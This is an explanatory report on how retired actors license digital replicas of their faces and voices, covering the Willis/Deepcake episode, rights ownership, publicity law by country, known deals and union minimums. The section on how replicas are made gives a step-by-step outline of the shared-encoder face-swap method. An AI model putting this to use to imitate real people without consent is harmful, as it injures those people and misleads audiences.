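# Licensing actors' digital likenesses for use after they retire: prices, consent and contracts

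## What does a retired actor license?

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real, identifiable performer's face, body or voice, which a producer uses for a performance the person never gave. It can put a retired actor into a new film, advertisement, game or audiobook. The actor normally agrees to this through a licence, a contract that permits stated uses of the likeness, usually for a fee and for a limited time. Press reports often call such a contract a sale of the actor's face, a description that misled many readers in the best-known case.

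Bruce Willis's family announced in March 2022 that he was retiring from acting because of aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech and understanding of language. On 30 September, GamesRadar+, following The Telegraph, reported that Willis was the first actor to sell the rights to his likeness for deepfakes, AI-made video or audio that realistically imitates a real person. The supposed buyer was Deepcake, which makes what it calls digital twins. According to Gizmodo's *Bruce Willis Sells His Face*, the sale was "in perpetuity".

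Within days Willis's representatives told The Hollywood Reporter that he had "no partnership or agreement with this Deepcake company". Deepcake agreed that there had been no sale. "The wording about rights is wrong," it told the BBC in a statement that No Film School reprinted, because the rights were Willis's "by default". A replica of Willis had appeared beside the Russian actor Azamat Musgaliev in a 2021 commercial for MegaFon, a Russian mobile phone operator, though Willis never went to the set. Deepcake maintained that he had given "his consent (and a lot of materials)" for the replica, according to The Daily Beast's *No, Bruce Willis Did Not Sell the Rights to His Face*. The Decoder's *Bruce Willis did not sell his face to an video AI company* (2022) reports that there was no agreement beyond that one commercial and that neither side planned another, which reconciles Deepcake's claim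 of consent with the representatives' denial.

Permission for one advertisement covers one client and one campaign, and a second advertisement needs new permission. A buyer of the likeness itself would decide on every later use, could turn other producers away, and might even be able to stop the actor from licensing his own face elsewhere. Bruce Willis gave permission for one advertisement the year before he retired, though the headlines said he had sold his likeness.

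### Four things in one deal

Part of the confusion arose because Deepcake had built a digital twin that could still produce Willis's face after the campaign ended, and people can easily mistake having the replica for having the rights. A deal of this kind can combine four separate things, which often have different owners.

| What the deal may cover | Usual owner | What that owner can do alone |
|---|---|---|
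| The actor's right in their face and voice | The actor | Permit or refuse a recognisable imitation |
| Copyright in old films, photographs and recordings | The studio, producer or photographer | Copy the material, show it and license clips |
| Rights in a character | The studio or the writer | Make new stories with a different actor in the part |
| The replica file or trained model | Whoever the contract names; failing that, the company that built it usually keeps it | Store it and run it, but not release the actor's likeness without permission |

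Suppose a producer wants a new scene with John McClane, the detective whom Willis played in *Die Hard*, looking as he did in 1988. Willis can license his face and voice, but not McClane, because the studio owns the character. The studio can cast another actor as McClane, but owning the character does not necessarily let it recreate Willis's likeness. A statement from Willis on Deepcake's website described the MegaFon advertisement as a "mini-movie in my usual action-comedy genre". The advertisement avoided most of these ownership issues because nobody owns a genre.

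In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), a US federal appeals court held that an actor does not lose the right in his own features by playing a character that someone else owns. Paramount, which owned the television comedy *Cheers*, had licensed its characters to a company that ran airport bars, and the company installed two animatronic figures that resembled the regulars Norm and Cliff. The actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued, and the court let their claim go ahead. The parties later settled, so no jury decided how closely the robots resembled the men. The court's principle applies fairly directly to digital replicas.

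Retired actors rarely own their old footage. Film companies generally take the copyright in a production by contract or by statute, and the photographer usually holds the copyright in a still. A retired actor may therefore be free to license a replica but have no right to supply the films needed to build it. Whether a developer needs the copyright owner's permission to train a model on those films is still disputed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers present such training as fair use and that rights holders have sued in response. The researchers, who work at Sony AI, also point out that copyright does not cover likeness. Permission from the copyright owner to use the footage therefore does not include permission to use the actor's likeness.

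The law is least settled on the file, and whoever makes a scan may not own a copyright in it. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a US appeals court refused copyright to digital models of cars because they copied the vehicles faithfully and added nothing original. A faithful scan of a face could be refused copyright for the same reason, though that case concerned cars and a court might find more creative choice in a finished replica. So the contract has to settle who keeps the file, who may run it and who must delete it. Without such terms, a company can hold a working twin while the actor holds the rights needed to use it, as apparently happened with Deepcake and Willis.

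Hutiri and colleagues observe that withdrawing a work has little effect once a model has learned from it, and that developers can train further models on the first one's output. A contract that mentions only "footage" or "scans" therefore leaves out the model, which remains after the actor withdraws the source material.

### How a replica is made

Producers build replicas from scans, from archive film or from sound recordings, and often mix them.

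For a scan, the actor sits inside a ring of cameras and makes a set of expressions while technicians photograph the head, and sometimes the whole body, from many angles under controlled light. Software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional model with skin texture, and artists add controls that move the jaw, brows and eyelids. A retired actor can still sit for a scan in an afternoon or two, but it records the face as it is now. To make the actor look younger, artists have to alter the model or use old films.

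Archive film needs no session at all. In one common method for replacing faces, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Technicians collect thousands of frames of the actor, crop them to the face and discard blurred or obstructed ones.
2. They film a stand-in performer playing the new scene and crop those frames in the same way.
3. They train a neural network with one encoder, *E*, which compresses any face into a short code, and two decoders, *D*<sub>actor</sub> and *D*<sub>stand-in</sub>, which each rebuild one person's face from that code.
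4. They feed frames of the stand-in through the encoder and then through the actor's decoder.
5. Artists blend the new face into the shot, match colour and grain, and repair frames where the result slips.

The fourth step works because of how the network learned in the third. For a frame *a* of the actor, training pushes *D*<sub>actor</sub>(*E*(*a*)) as close as possible to *a*, and for a frame *s* of the stand-in it pushes *D*<sub>stand-in</sub>(*E*(*s*)) towards *s*. The same encoder processes both faces, so its code comes to capture what they have in common, such as head angle, gaze direction and mouth shape. Each decoder learns one person's appearance. Computing *D*<sub>actor</sub>(*E*(*s*)) then gives the actor's face with the stand-in's expression.

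The choice of training films also determines how old the actor looks. According to the statement on Deepcake's site, the network learned from *Die Hard* and *The Fifth Element*, so the character resembled Willis as he looked "at that time", meaning 1988 to 1997. For an actor with a long career, a contract can permit the use of their likeness at one age and leave out others.

To recreate a voice, engineers clean up old recordings and train a model on the actor's timbre and pronunciation. The model can then read a typed script aloud, or another performer can speak the lines while the software changes the sound of the voice and keeps the performer's timing and emphasis. Directors who care about delivery have good reason to prefer the second method, because they can ask the performer for another take.

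The stand-in does much of the acting in these methods. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, noted in 2022 that parody deepfakes of Tom Cruise had drawn millions of views. Miles Fisher, an actor who already resembled Cruise and could imitate his manner, performed in the best-known of them, and the clips would have been far less convincing without him. A licence from the famous actor does not cover the stand-in's work, so the producer needs a second contract. The retired actor is also lending their name and face to the stand-in's choices about how to play a scene. Newer video generators can make a clip from a few reference pictures and a written instruction, with no stand-in. Whoever writes the instruction and picks the result then makes those choices.

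### What the law protects while the actor is alive

A producer has less reason to pay for a likeness that anyone may use for nothing. The value of a licence therefore rests partly on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, face, voice and other marks of identity. Countries differ a good deal over whether such a right exists and what kind of right it is. (Some extend it past death, which a later section takes up.)

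**United States.** The right comes from state statutes and court decisions, so it varies by state. California prohibits knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising without consent, and a person who sues successfully can recover their losses and the user's profits. New York requires written consent for use in advertising or trade. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, applies to simulated voices and to people who distribute tools made mainly for unauthorised imitation. Illinois's statute has covered digital replicas since January 2025.

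Courts had protected some voices earlier. When Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial in the 1980s, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her, and a federal appeals court held in 1988 that Midler could sue. A retired actor who declines an offer and then hears an imitation of their voice is in a similar position.

Under the older law, at least, an American actor has a stronger case against an unauthorised advertisement than against an unauthorised film. Olivia de Havilland, who had long since retired, sued the broadcaster FX at the age of 100 over the series *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. A California appeals court rejected the claim in 2018 on free-speech grounds. A court might treat a photorealistic digital replica differently from an actor in costume.

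**Britain.** English law has no general right in one's own image, as the Court of Appeal repeated in 2015 in the singer Rihanna's case against Topshop over a T-shirt that carried her photograph. She won through a passing off claim, which required her to show that buyers would wrongly think she had approved the shirt. Passing off is hard to use against digital replicas because a video clearly labelled as an unauthorised AI imitation may not mislead anyone about endorsement. British performers also have statutory rights in recordings of their performances, but those rights do not clearly cover a new imitation.

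On 30 November 2026 the performers' union Equity published an open letter asking the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights". Signatories included Ian McKellen, Judi Dench, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and Emma Thompson. According to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026), the right would cover voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, and would belong to politicians and the general public as well as performers. Counts of the signatures vary. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports both Equity's figure of more than 5,000 members and The Guardian's "more than two dozen", which probably counts only the famous names. Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026) reports more than 6,000.

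Passing off, data protection and defamation are among the laws that can already apply to deepfakes in Europe and beyond, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The letter's signatories therefore went too far when they wrote, "Currently, there are no protections in place." Their complaint is fairer if they meant that none of these laws was made to deal with deepfakes and that each leaves gaps. The letter is mainly about malicious copies, but the right it asks for would matter to licensing too. At present, a British actor who licenses a replica is largely offering cooperation and a promise not to sue. With a personality right, the actor could also offer the licensee some assurance that others may not replicate the actor without paying.

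**Denmark.** Denmark has drafted a right of this kind but has not yet enacted it. The Culture Minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that she hoped it would take effect at the New Year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that day that parliament still had to approve it. It is therefore too early to rely on the right in a licence signed in 2026. Several accounts wrongly treat it as law already, including Hutiri and colleagues, who wrote in April 2026 that Denmark had changed its copyright law.

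The Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, an earlier version of the bill now before parliament, contains two protections, though the current bill may differ. Section 73a prohibits making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. Section 65a contains a similar rule for imitations of a performer's performance. Satire, parody and social criticism are exempt from section 73a unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Both rules concern release to the public, so a company could apparently build a replica without consent as long as it kept the replica to itself.

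Section 73a of the draft covers everyone, including foreign nationals, while section 65a, the performers' rule, covers only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area. A retired American could object to a copy of his face in Denmark but could not use the performers' rule. The main remedy is removal from online platforms, and breaking either rule carries no criminal penalty under the Copyright Act. The new rules would govern only agreements made after the act takes effect.

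Lawyers also disagree about what sort of right this would be. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) examines the decision to put section 73a in a copyright statute. The classification matters to a licensor because an owner can generally sell an economic copyright outright, whereas a personality right in continental Europe tends to stay with the person, who can permit uses but cannot transfer the right itself. Deepcake's remark that Willis "couldn't sell anyone any rights" fits a personality right much better than an economic copyright, but it describes American law poorly, since people do assign publicity rights there.

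**China.** People in China have had a statutory right to their own portrait for decades, and the Civil Code that took effect in January 2021 updated it. A portrait is any image from which others can identify the person. Making, using or publishing one requires consent, with listed exceptions. The code also forbids forging a portrait by technical means. The same rules apply to the voice, with adjustments.

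The code also requires courts to resolve doubts about a licence's wording in favour of the person who grants it. If the contract sets no clear term, either side may end it on reasonable notice. Even under a fixed term, the person who granted the licence may withdraw early for good cause, although they may owe compensation. An American-style perpetual licence would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

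The Beijing Internet Court applied the voice rule to AI in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave the recordings to a software firm that used them to make a synthetic voice. The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include a right to turn her voice into an AI product, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. The decision may be the most useful so far for actors whose former employers still hold their recordings, though it is not binding outside China.

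### What retirement changes

A working actor's fee pays for time and effort as well as permission to use the result. A retired actor supplies no new labour. The producer gets consent, possibly some help, and the assurance that the actor will not object. Under the contracts of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors and other performers, a retired actor's replica usually counts as an "independently created digital replica", one that a producer makes without employing the performer on the production. This category has its own pay rules.

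Being alive matters more here than being retired, because a living actor can say which decade of their career the replica should resemble, lend private recordings, approve the stand-in and watch a cut before release. Deepcake's mention of "a lot of materials" suggests that Willis's side did some of this, but the reports do not establish how much he took part himself. Hutiri and colleagues distinguish three points at which a person can give or withhold consent: when a developer trains the model, when someone asks it for a new output, and when someone distributes that output. They developed this distinction for music, but it suits retired actors well. An actor who consents only to the training has little control over later performances unless they must also approve each one.

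An actor's refusal can have an effect even without a lawsuit. Scarlett Johansson declined OpenAI's request to use her voice for an assistant, and the company then released one called Sky that many listeners thought sounded like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. It withdrew Sky after Johansson's lawyers contacted the company, and no court ever ruled on the dispute. Johansson is a working star with lawyers available, whereas a retired character actor may not hear of a copy for months. The retired actor also cannot prevent a studio from recasting an old part or creating a synthetic performer, an AI-made character that resembles no real person.

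Aphasia can make it hard for an actor to read a contract, question a producer or explain an objection, even though it does not in itself deprive them of judgment. An actor who retires because of such a condition may need someone else to speak for them long before an heir takes on that role.

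## Who pays for these likenesses, and what do known deals show?

Film and television producers, advertisers, game publishers, AI companies and makers of short phone dramas buy the use of actors' faces and voices. What they pay stars is mostly secret because the contracts usually bind both sides to confidentiality, while platforms that want thousands of ordinary people to sign up have to advertise their rates. Published figures therefore over-represent cheap, standard deals. For retired or elderly stars, press reports give a rough price in two cases. The Taiwanese film star Joey Wong reportedly received a seven-figure sum for a three-year game licence, and Meta reportedly paid several celebrities, including Judi Dench, millions of dollars for their voices.

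### Film, television and advertising

In film and television, the production company signs with the actor, or with a company the actor owns, and separately hires a visual-effects or voice firm to make the replica. The actor's agent takes a commission, usually 10% in the United States. Producers rarely publish these sums. The public numbers are union minimums, and a star can ask for far more.

James Earl Jones was 91 when Lucasfilm, with his permission, recreated his Darth Vader voice for the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* (2022). Respeecher, a Ukrainian voice company, built the replica from old recordings. Jones's fee has never become public. A film with a replica of Val Kilmer drew more attention, but Kilmer had died, so his family made the decision.

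Advertising deals are no more transparent. Nobody has disclosed what MegaFon paid for its Willis commercial or how much of the money he received, so other retired actors can't use the best-known replica advertisement as a price reference.

Several companies supply advertisers with the faces of people who are not famous. McGowan (2026), in *In China, people rent their faces to AI for $15 to $700*, describes three of them:

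- Twinnin runs a registry where people license their faces for commercial AI use. It said in April 2026 that it had signed more than 200.
- Avail, in New York, launched a tool in September 2026 that turns one shoot with an influencer into dozens of AI-edited versions of the same advertisement.
- Hour One, in Tel Aviv, was already paying people a small sum in 2021 each time a client licensed a video with their face in it.

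McGowan gives no rate for any of the three. Their catalogue rates would be a poor guide to a retired star's fee anyway, because a client who just wants a pleasant presenter can choose among hundreds of faces and doesn't have to deal with a particular star such as Willis.

### Joey Wong's game licence

Wong (also written Joey Wang) became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* (1987) and retired from acting in 2004. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 she licensed her face as it had looked in her twenties and thirties to *Tianxia*, a game from the Chinese company NetEase. The contract limited the uses, specified the age range and ran for a fixed term. The parties did not disclose the fee, but media later reported a seven-figure sum for three years.

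That is the closest thing to a public price for a living, retired actor's likeness, but it is imprecise, because seven figures can mean anything from 1 million to just under 10 million. If the reports meant yuan, the currency Tang uses throughout, Wong received between about $150,000 and $1.5 million, or roughly $50,000 to $500,000 a year. It is also unclear how much she kept after any agent's commission. NetEase may have built the character itself, in which case it didn't have to pay a separate replica maker.

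Wong gave up little for the money. She let one company use her likeness from part of her career for three years, and under the reported terms she can then license the same face again or refuse to. Other game deals provide little basis for comparison. James Earl Jones's voice was also used in *Fortnite*, for instance, but no price has been published.

### Judi Dench and Meta's assistant

In August 2024 Meta was offering Hollywood celebrities millions of dollars for the right to record their voices and use them in AI projects, Bloomberg reported (Shaw, 2024). Reuters, citing The New York Times, said that Judi Dench and the comedians Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key were among those in talks, and that Hollywood's top talent agencies were taking part. By late September the American radio programme Marketplace (2024) was reporting that the celebrities had signed multimillion-dollar contracts.

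Dench was 89 when she made the deal. She had not formally retired, but she had said that failing eyesight kept her from film work. Two years later she signed Equity's letter asking for personality rights. This is consistent with the deal, since someone who has sold the use of their voice for a large sum has good reason to want the law to stop others from using it without permission.

None of these reports gives a figure for Dench alone. The fee also covered recording sessions, which a retired actor licensing only old recordings would not do. But the Meta deals suggest that a large technology company will pay far more for a famous voice than a small producer could, and that an elderly performer can earn such a fee without appearing on set.

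### Michael Caine's agreement with ElevenLabs

Caine announced his retirement on BBC radio on 14 October 2023, when he was 90 and his last film, *The Great Escaper*, had just come out. He had been promising to retire for some time, and FOX 4's *Michael Caine retires from acting after decades-long career* (2023) quotes him as adding, "Well, I am now." But The Express Tribune's *Michael Caine, 92, to return from retirement* (2025) reported that he was expected to play a priest again in *The Last Witch Hunter 2*, although he had not yet concluded a deal.

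In November 2025 ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, announced that Caine had licensed his voice. The announcement covered ElevenReader, an app that reads books and other text aloud, and the Iconic Marketplace, a catalogue where companies can look for a famous voice and ask to use it in their own projects. The marketplace opened with more than 25 other voices.

A company that wants to use Caine's voice in an advertisement needs approval for that use from the rights holder, meaning the performer or an authorised representative. According to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, the company first submits a request describing the format, purpose, audience and intended use. ElevenLabs then puts it in touch with the rights holder, who considers the content, whether the brand is a good fit and whether the performer is available. If the rights holder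 agrees, the two sides sign a licence that should state the uses, territories and duration. The process can take several weeks or longer for a well-known person.

PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* compares this to a talent agency and says ElevenLabs requires signed terms before anyone generates audio. The comparison is fair for the request itself, but an actor hired through an agency then gives the performance, whereas here the customer directs the software, adjusts the delivery and tries different versions. ElevenLabs describes approval of each project but does not mention a right to hear the finished recording. An actor who wants that right should have it written into the licence.

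ElevenLabs' catalogue currently lists 26 real people, most of them dead, including John Wayne, Judy Garland and Laurence Olivier. It also lists 13 toy and game characters, such as Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of dead celebrities, brought some of the voices to ElevenLabs. Caine is one of the few people listed who could answer a request himself, but ElevenLabs has not said whether he or a representative does so.

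#### The *Odyssey* audiobook

ElevenLabs itself has made the most substantial public use of Caine's replica so far. On 23 June 2026 it released an audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey* that runs 13 hours and 19 minutes, according to ElevenReader's *The Odyssey* (2026). Caine's replica narrates, and 20 other AI voices play the characters. TheWrap reported that four producers made the audiobook in six weeks, with AI music and sound effects. They used William Cullen Bryant's translation from the 1870s, which is out of copyright.

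Caine did not read the poem himself. He mainly advised on tuning the replica, according to AInauten's *You’re only supposed to blow the bloody hooves off*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. Recording it the usual way would have taken the 93-year-old many days in a booth.

The timing had much to do with Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, which was due in American cinemas on 17 July. Caine has appeared in many of Nolan's films but not in this one. ElevenLabs also wanted to show what an authorised famous voice could do, as Jack McDermott, who leads its mobile marketing, explained to The New York Times. The audiobook is free, so there are no sales on which Caine could earn a royalty. ElevenLabs made the replica, produced the recording and distributed it without an outside publisher, so the audiobook is weak evidence of what one would pay for Caine's voice.

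Edoardo Ballerini, a working audiobook narrator, fears that publishers will license such voices for more and more books and leave less work for everyone else, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin*. A retired star gives up no bookings by licensing a voice, so other people would bear the loss Ballerini describes.

#### What nobody has disclosed

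ElevenLabs and Caine have not disclosed a fee, whether he received money in advance, or what share he, ElevenLabs and any agent each get when a company licenses his voice. How long the agreement lasts and whether it prevents him from licensing his voice to a competitor are not publicly known. ElevenLabs also has not said how many companies have asked to use Caine's voice or how many he has turned down.

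Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Variety, reports that the agreement lets ElevenLabs use the cloned voice commercially. It is unclear from this whether the company needed separate permission for the *Odyssey*. Caine praised the production in a statement, so he evidently did not object to it.

One later use looks more like a favour than a sale. In August 2026 Caine lent his replica to a study testing how well listeners can tell it from genuine recordings of him. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) mentions no payment to him. It says that he polices unauthorised uses of his name, image and likeness, which protects the value of authorised use.

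### Matthew McConaughey keeps his voice to himself

ElevenLabs announced its arrangements with Caine and Matthew McConaughey on the same day, but they are different kinds of deal. McConaughey, who is still working, is both an investor in the company and a customer. ElevenLabs uses a copy of his voice to produce a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*. He invested an undisclosed sum and had worked with the company since 2022, according to TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas*.

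He has not licensed the voice to anyone else, according to McGowan, and the Iconic Marketplace does not list him. He chooses every word the replica speaks, because the newsletter is his. Any money he makes from the arrangement will come from his shares in ElevenLabs or a larger readership in Spanish. Caine, by contrast, has made his voice available for strangers to request.

A retired actor could copy either arrangement. McConaughey's suits someone with a memoir to read or an audience to write to, and strangers don't write the scripts. But it brings in no licence fees, and few retired actors will have the chance to invest early in a successful AI company.

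### Voices that anyone can hire

ElevenLabs also runs a much larger market, the Voice Library, which is open to people who aren't famous. People upload a high-quality clone of their own voice and choose the permitted kinds of use, a price tier and a notice period of up to two years. Other customers then generate speech with the voice, and its owner is paid according to how much they use it. Owners can withdraw a voice, but existing users may keep using it until the notice period ends. The main difference from the Iconic Marketplace is that owners don't approve each project.

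ElevenLabs said in 2026 that these voices had earned their owners more than $22 million, twice the total of six months earlier, and that more than 10,400 people were earning money from them. That works out to an average of about $2,100 per person.

The $22 million behind that average is everything ElevenLabs has paid since the scheme began in February 2024, a date given in its *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*, so the average is not a yearly income. Many of the 10,400 owners will also have joined much later. The roughly $11 million paid in the last six months is a better guide to recent income. Shared equally, it comes to about $175 a month each. The typical owner probably earns less, because customers favour a few popular voices. The count excludes people who uploaded a voice and earned nothing.

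Some contributors to ElevenLabs' voice library do very well. Simon Patrick, who began by producing his daughter's audiobooks, lives on the income from his British voice. Jessica Anne Bogart, a professional who has worked on well-known animated series, made more from the library than from the previous five years of her acting career. ElevenLabs chose these stories to attract new contributors, and it did not say how much Bogart's acting had paid.

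An independent author can produce a whole audiobook for under $100 in credits, while Patrick had faced a price of more than $3,000 a title for conventional production. ElevenLabs does not disclose what share of customers' payments goes to voice owners. The library is still a realistic way into the market for a retired character actor with a good voice and no famous name, because it requires neither an agent nor a buyer who knows the actor's films. The actor would be competing with more than 10,000 other voices and would have to accept scripts they had not seen.

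### Faces for short phone dramas

China has the busiest open market for faces. It serves micro-dramas, series for mobile phones that typically run to dozens of episodes of a few minutes each. Producers there released about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to an industry association that Tang cites, and AI generated more than 95% of them. (McGowan's version of the same figure is that more than 95% used AI somewhere in production, which is a weaker claim.)

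These series have very small budgets. According to Tang, a standard 60-episode series costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with live actors and as little as 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, with AI. Hongguo, a drama platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, guarantees producers around 100,000 yuan for an AI project. If Wong's fee was in yuan, it would have equalled at least ten of those guarantees. A producer on this scale cannot pay that much for one person's likeness.

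Instead, producers buy cheap faces, often many at a time. They usually buy a few photographs, which software animates into a character. In Zhu (朱, 2026), *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意*, a Chinese newspaper report on the trade, a director says the bought faces mostly go to minor characters, because a series may need a dozen or more supporting parts. Li (2026), in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, and Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) both give price ranges from the state broadcaster CCTV. The table converts all fees at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar.

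| Whose face | What the buyer gets | Fee in yuan | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | One short video | About 100; some platforms set a minimum of 500 | 15; 74 | Sixth Tone, Li |
| Person listed on ActID | One episode | 99–500 | 15–74 | McGowan |
| Fifty people in one purchase | One drama, with no end date | 10,000, or 200 a face | 1,480, or 30 a face | Tang |
| Unknown face | One project, not exclusive | 500–1,500 | 74–220 | Tang |
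| Ordinary person or minor actor | Lifetime buyout | 500–1,500 | 74–220 | Zhu |
| Lower-tier actor or influencer | One project, not exclusive | 3,000–5,000 | 440–740 | Tang |
| Professional actor | Varies | Several thousand, up to 10,000 | Up to 1,480 | Li |

The price range is the same for one project as for a lifetime. Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with a contract at a large production house, was offered 500 yuan for a year. "So my face is worth just 500 yuan a year?" she wrote online. Prices this low leave little room to bargain over terms, and when Dai asked to look further into the conditions, the director showed no interest. If Wong's fee was in yuan, her licence paid at least 600 times as much per year as Dai was offered.

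Advertised fees widen the range further. McGowan cites listings from about $7 to $15,000, but these are only asking prices.

#### Who takes a cut

ActID, a Shenzhen platform that opened in March 2026, takes 10% of each payment. Chinese platforms typically take about 30%, according to Sixth Tone. On a 500 yuan fee, a performer would receive 450 yuan through ActID and 350 yuan through a platform that takes 30%.

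Zhu found that agencies had also opened to find faces for producers, and that some companies put likeness clauses in the contracts of actors they already manage. One director described ten-year contracts with a basic wage plus commission. An actor who signed such a contract years ago should check it before negotiating a replica deal, because a former manager may already hold the rights a new buyer wants.

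#### Most people earn little

Sixth Tone reported in October 2026 that many people who had offered their faces months earlier had received few requests or none. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, listed her face on ActID in May. She expected buyers to offer 500 to 1,000 yuan for commercial use, but no studio had asked for her. She also hoped the listing would help reveal anyone using her face without permission.

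ActID's own figures are consistent with this. According to MIA Market, it had around 800 registered users, roughly 300 of whom had licensed their image, and two productions had used about ten faces in total, or about one licensor in thirty. Some users reportedly earned as much as 5,000 yuan, but they must have been a small minority.

The industry made well over 100,000 series in three months but has little use for these people, partly because a producer can now invent a convincing face. Sanxing, a company that makes AI micro-dramas, told Li that careful prompts and repeated refinement can produce distinctive characters without using a real person's face. Other producers copy a stranger's photographs and pay nothing. A real face is worth buying mainly when audiences already know it, and a production executive told CCTV that companies chiefly want celebrities and popular short-drama performers.

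Older stars have benefited from that preference. Before he died, the veteran actor You Benchang authorised an AI short drama to use his face and voice, and the actor Lawrence Ng has licensed his younger likeness. Qi Wei, who is still working, also produced the animated series in which her avatar stars, so she may benefit from its success as well as receiving a fee. No price has been published for any of the three arrangements.

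Claims that a star has signed a likeness deal need checking, as they did with Willis. In April 2026 the streaming company iQiyi announced an "AI artist library" and said more than 100 performers had agreed to join. Several actors whose names circulated online, including Yu Hewei and Zhang Ruoyun, then denied having signed any AI authorisation. In Zhu's June report, an employee of an AI drama company said that big stars would never license their likenesses, but Wong did so in July.

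Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai who spoke to Tang, advises unknown actors to sell early and established ones to be careful in their prime, since each licence may lose them a real part. Retired actors don't run that risk. Liu also expects prices to fall once the market has enough faces, but that matters much less to somebody like Wong, whose face a producer cannot replace with another from the catalogue.

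## What must a producer pay under union agreements?

Few retired actors can negotiate as Joey Wong did, but a producer who has signed a SAG-AFTRA agreement usually owes them at least scale, the minimum pay the agreement allows. The union has separate agreements for film and television, commercials, and video games, which define and price replicas differently. For a studio film made now, the minimum is $1,283 plus residuals, the further payments due when a film is shown again or reaches a new market. Using a replica in a commercial that runs on streaming platforms for a year costs more than $10,000. In games, producers can pay for a replica's speech by the line.

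### Film and television

The minimum in film and television depends on whether the producer employs the actor on the production. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that followed that year's strike, divides replicas of principal performers into two categories. An employment-based digital replica comes from the performer's job on a particular film or programme. An independently created digital replica has to meet three conditions:

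- It gives the clear impression of a real performer whose face or voice people can recognise.
- It plays a character, not the performer as himself or herself.
- The performer has no employment arrangement for that role in that production.

A retired actor's replica normally qualifies as independently created, regardless of who built the file. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the category more narrowly than the 2023 definition, as replicas that the producer did not make, such as one the performer already had. Under the 2023 definition, a replica that a studio built from its own archive could still count as independently created.

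Old scans probably fall into the same category. The employment-based rules cover only performers whose contracts date from early 2024 or later, so a scan from a film shot in 2012 does not qualify. Using that scan in a new film today without employing the actor would seem to meet all three conditions.

#### What changed in 2026

Under the 2023 terms, a producer who wanted an independently created replica needed the actor's written consent and had to bargain over the fee, but there was no minimum. The producer also owed pension and health contributions on the agreed fee.

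SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new agreement in June 2026, with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. A producer who uses an independently created replica must now pay at least the day performer rate, the union minimum for an actor hired by the day. The producer must also pay residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

The rate comes from the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) of the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. A day performer earns at least $1,283 until the end of June 2027, and 3% annual rises take that to $1,402 in the last year of the agreement. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), a notice for independent film-makers, lists lower daily minimums of $834, $449 and $257 for three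 classes of low-budget production. The lower rates would presumably apply to replicas in those films.

#### One day's pay, or pay for every day?

The agents' summary gives the day rate as the minimum "for use of" a replica, which could mean one payment for the whole film or one for each day the actor would have worked. If a retired actor's replica appears in a studio film that starts shooting in October 2026, in scenes that would have taken ten days to perform in person, the minimum would be ten times as large under the second reading.

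| | One payment for the film | Payment for each of ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee | $1,283 | $12,830 |
| Pension and health contributions at 22% | $282 | $2,823 |
| Producer's cost before residuals | $1,565 | $15,653 |

The phrase in the agents' summary seems more likely to mean a single payment, because it doesn't mention counting days. The 2023 negotiators spelled out the count where they wanted one. For an employment-based replica that replaces an actor in the film they were hired for, the producer estimates in good faith how many production days the scenes would have needed and pays for all of them. But a summary may leave out such details, so an actor's agent should check the 2026 memorandum before quoting a minimum.

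If the producer owes only a single payment, the minimum payment for a substantial part is very low. Hiring a working actor for two weeks at the weekly scale of $4,456 would cost $8,912, about seven times as much. The producer saves less than the difference, because they still have to pay the company that makes the replica and often a stand-in who does the acting.

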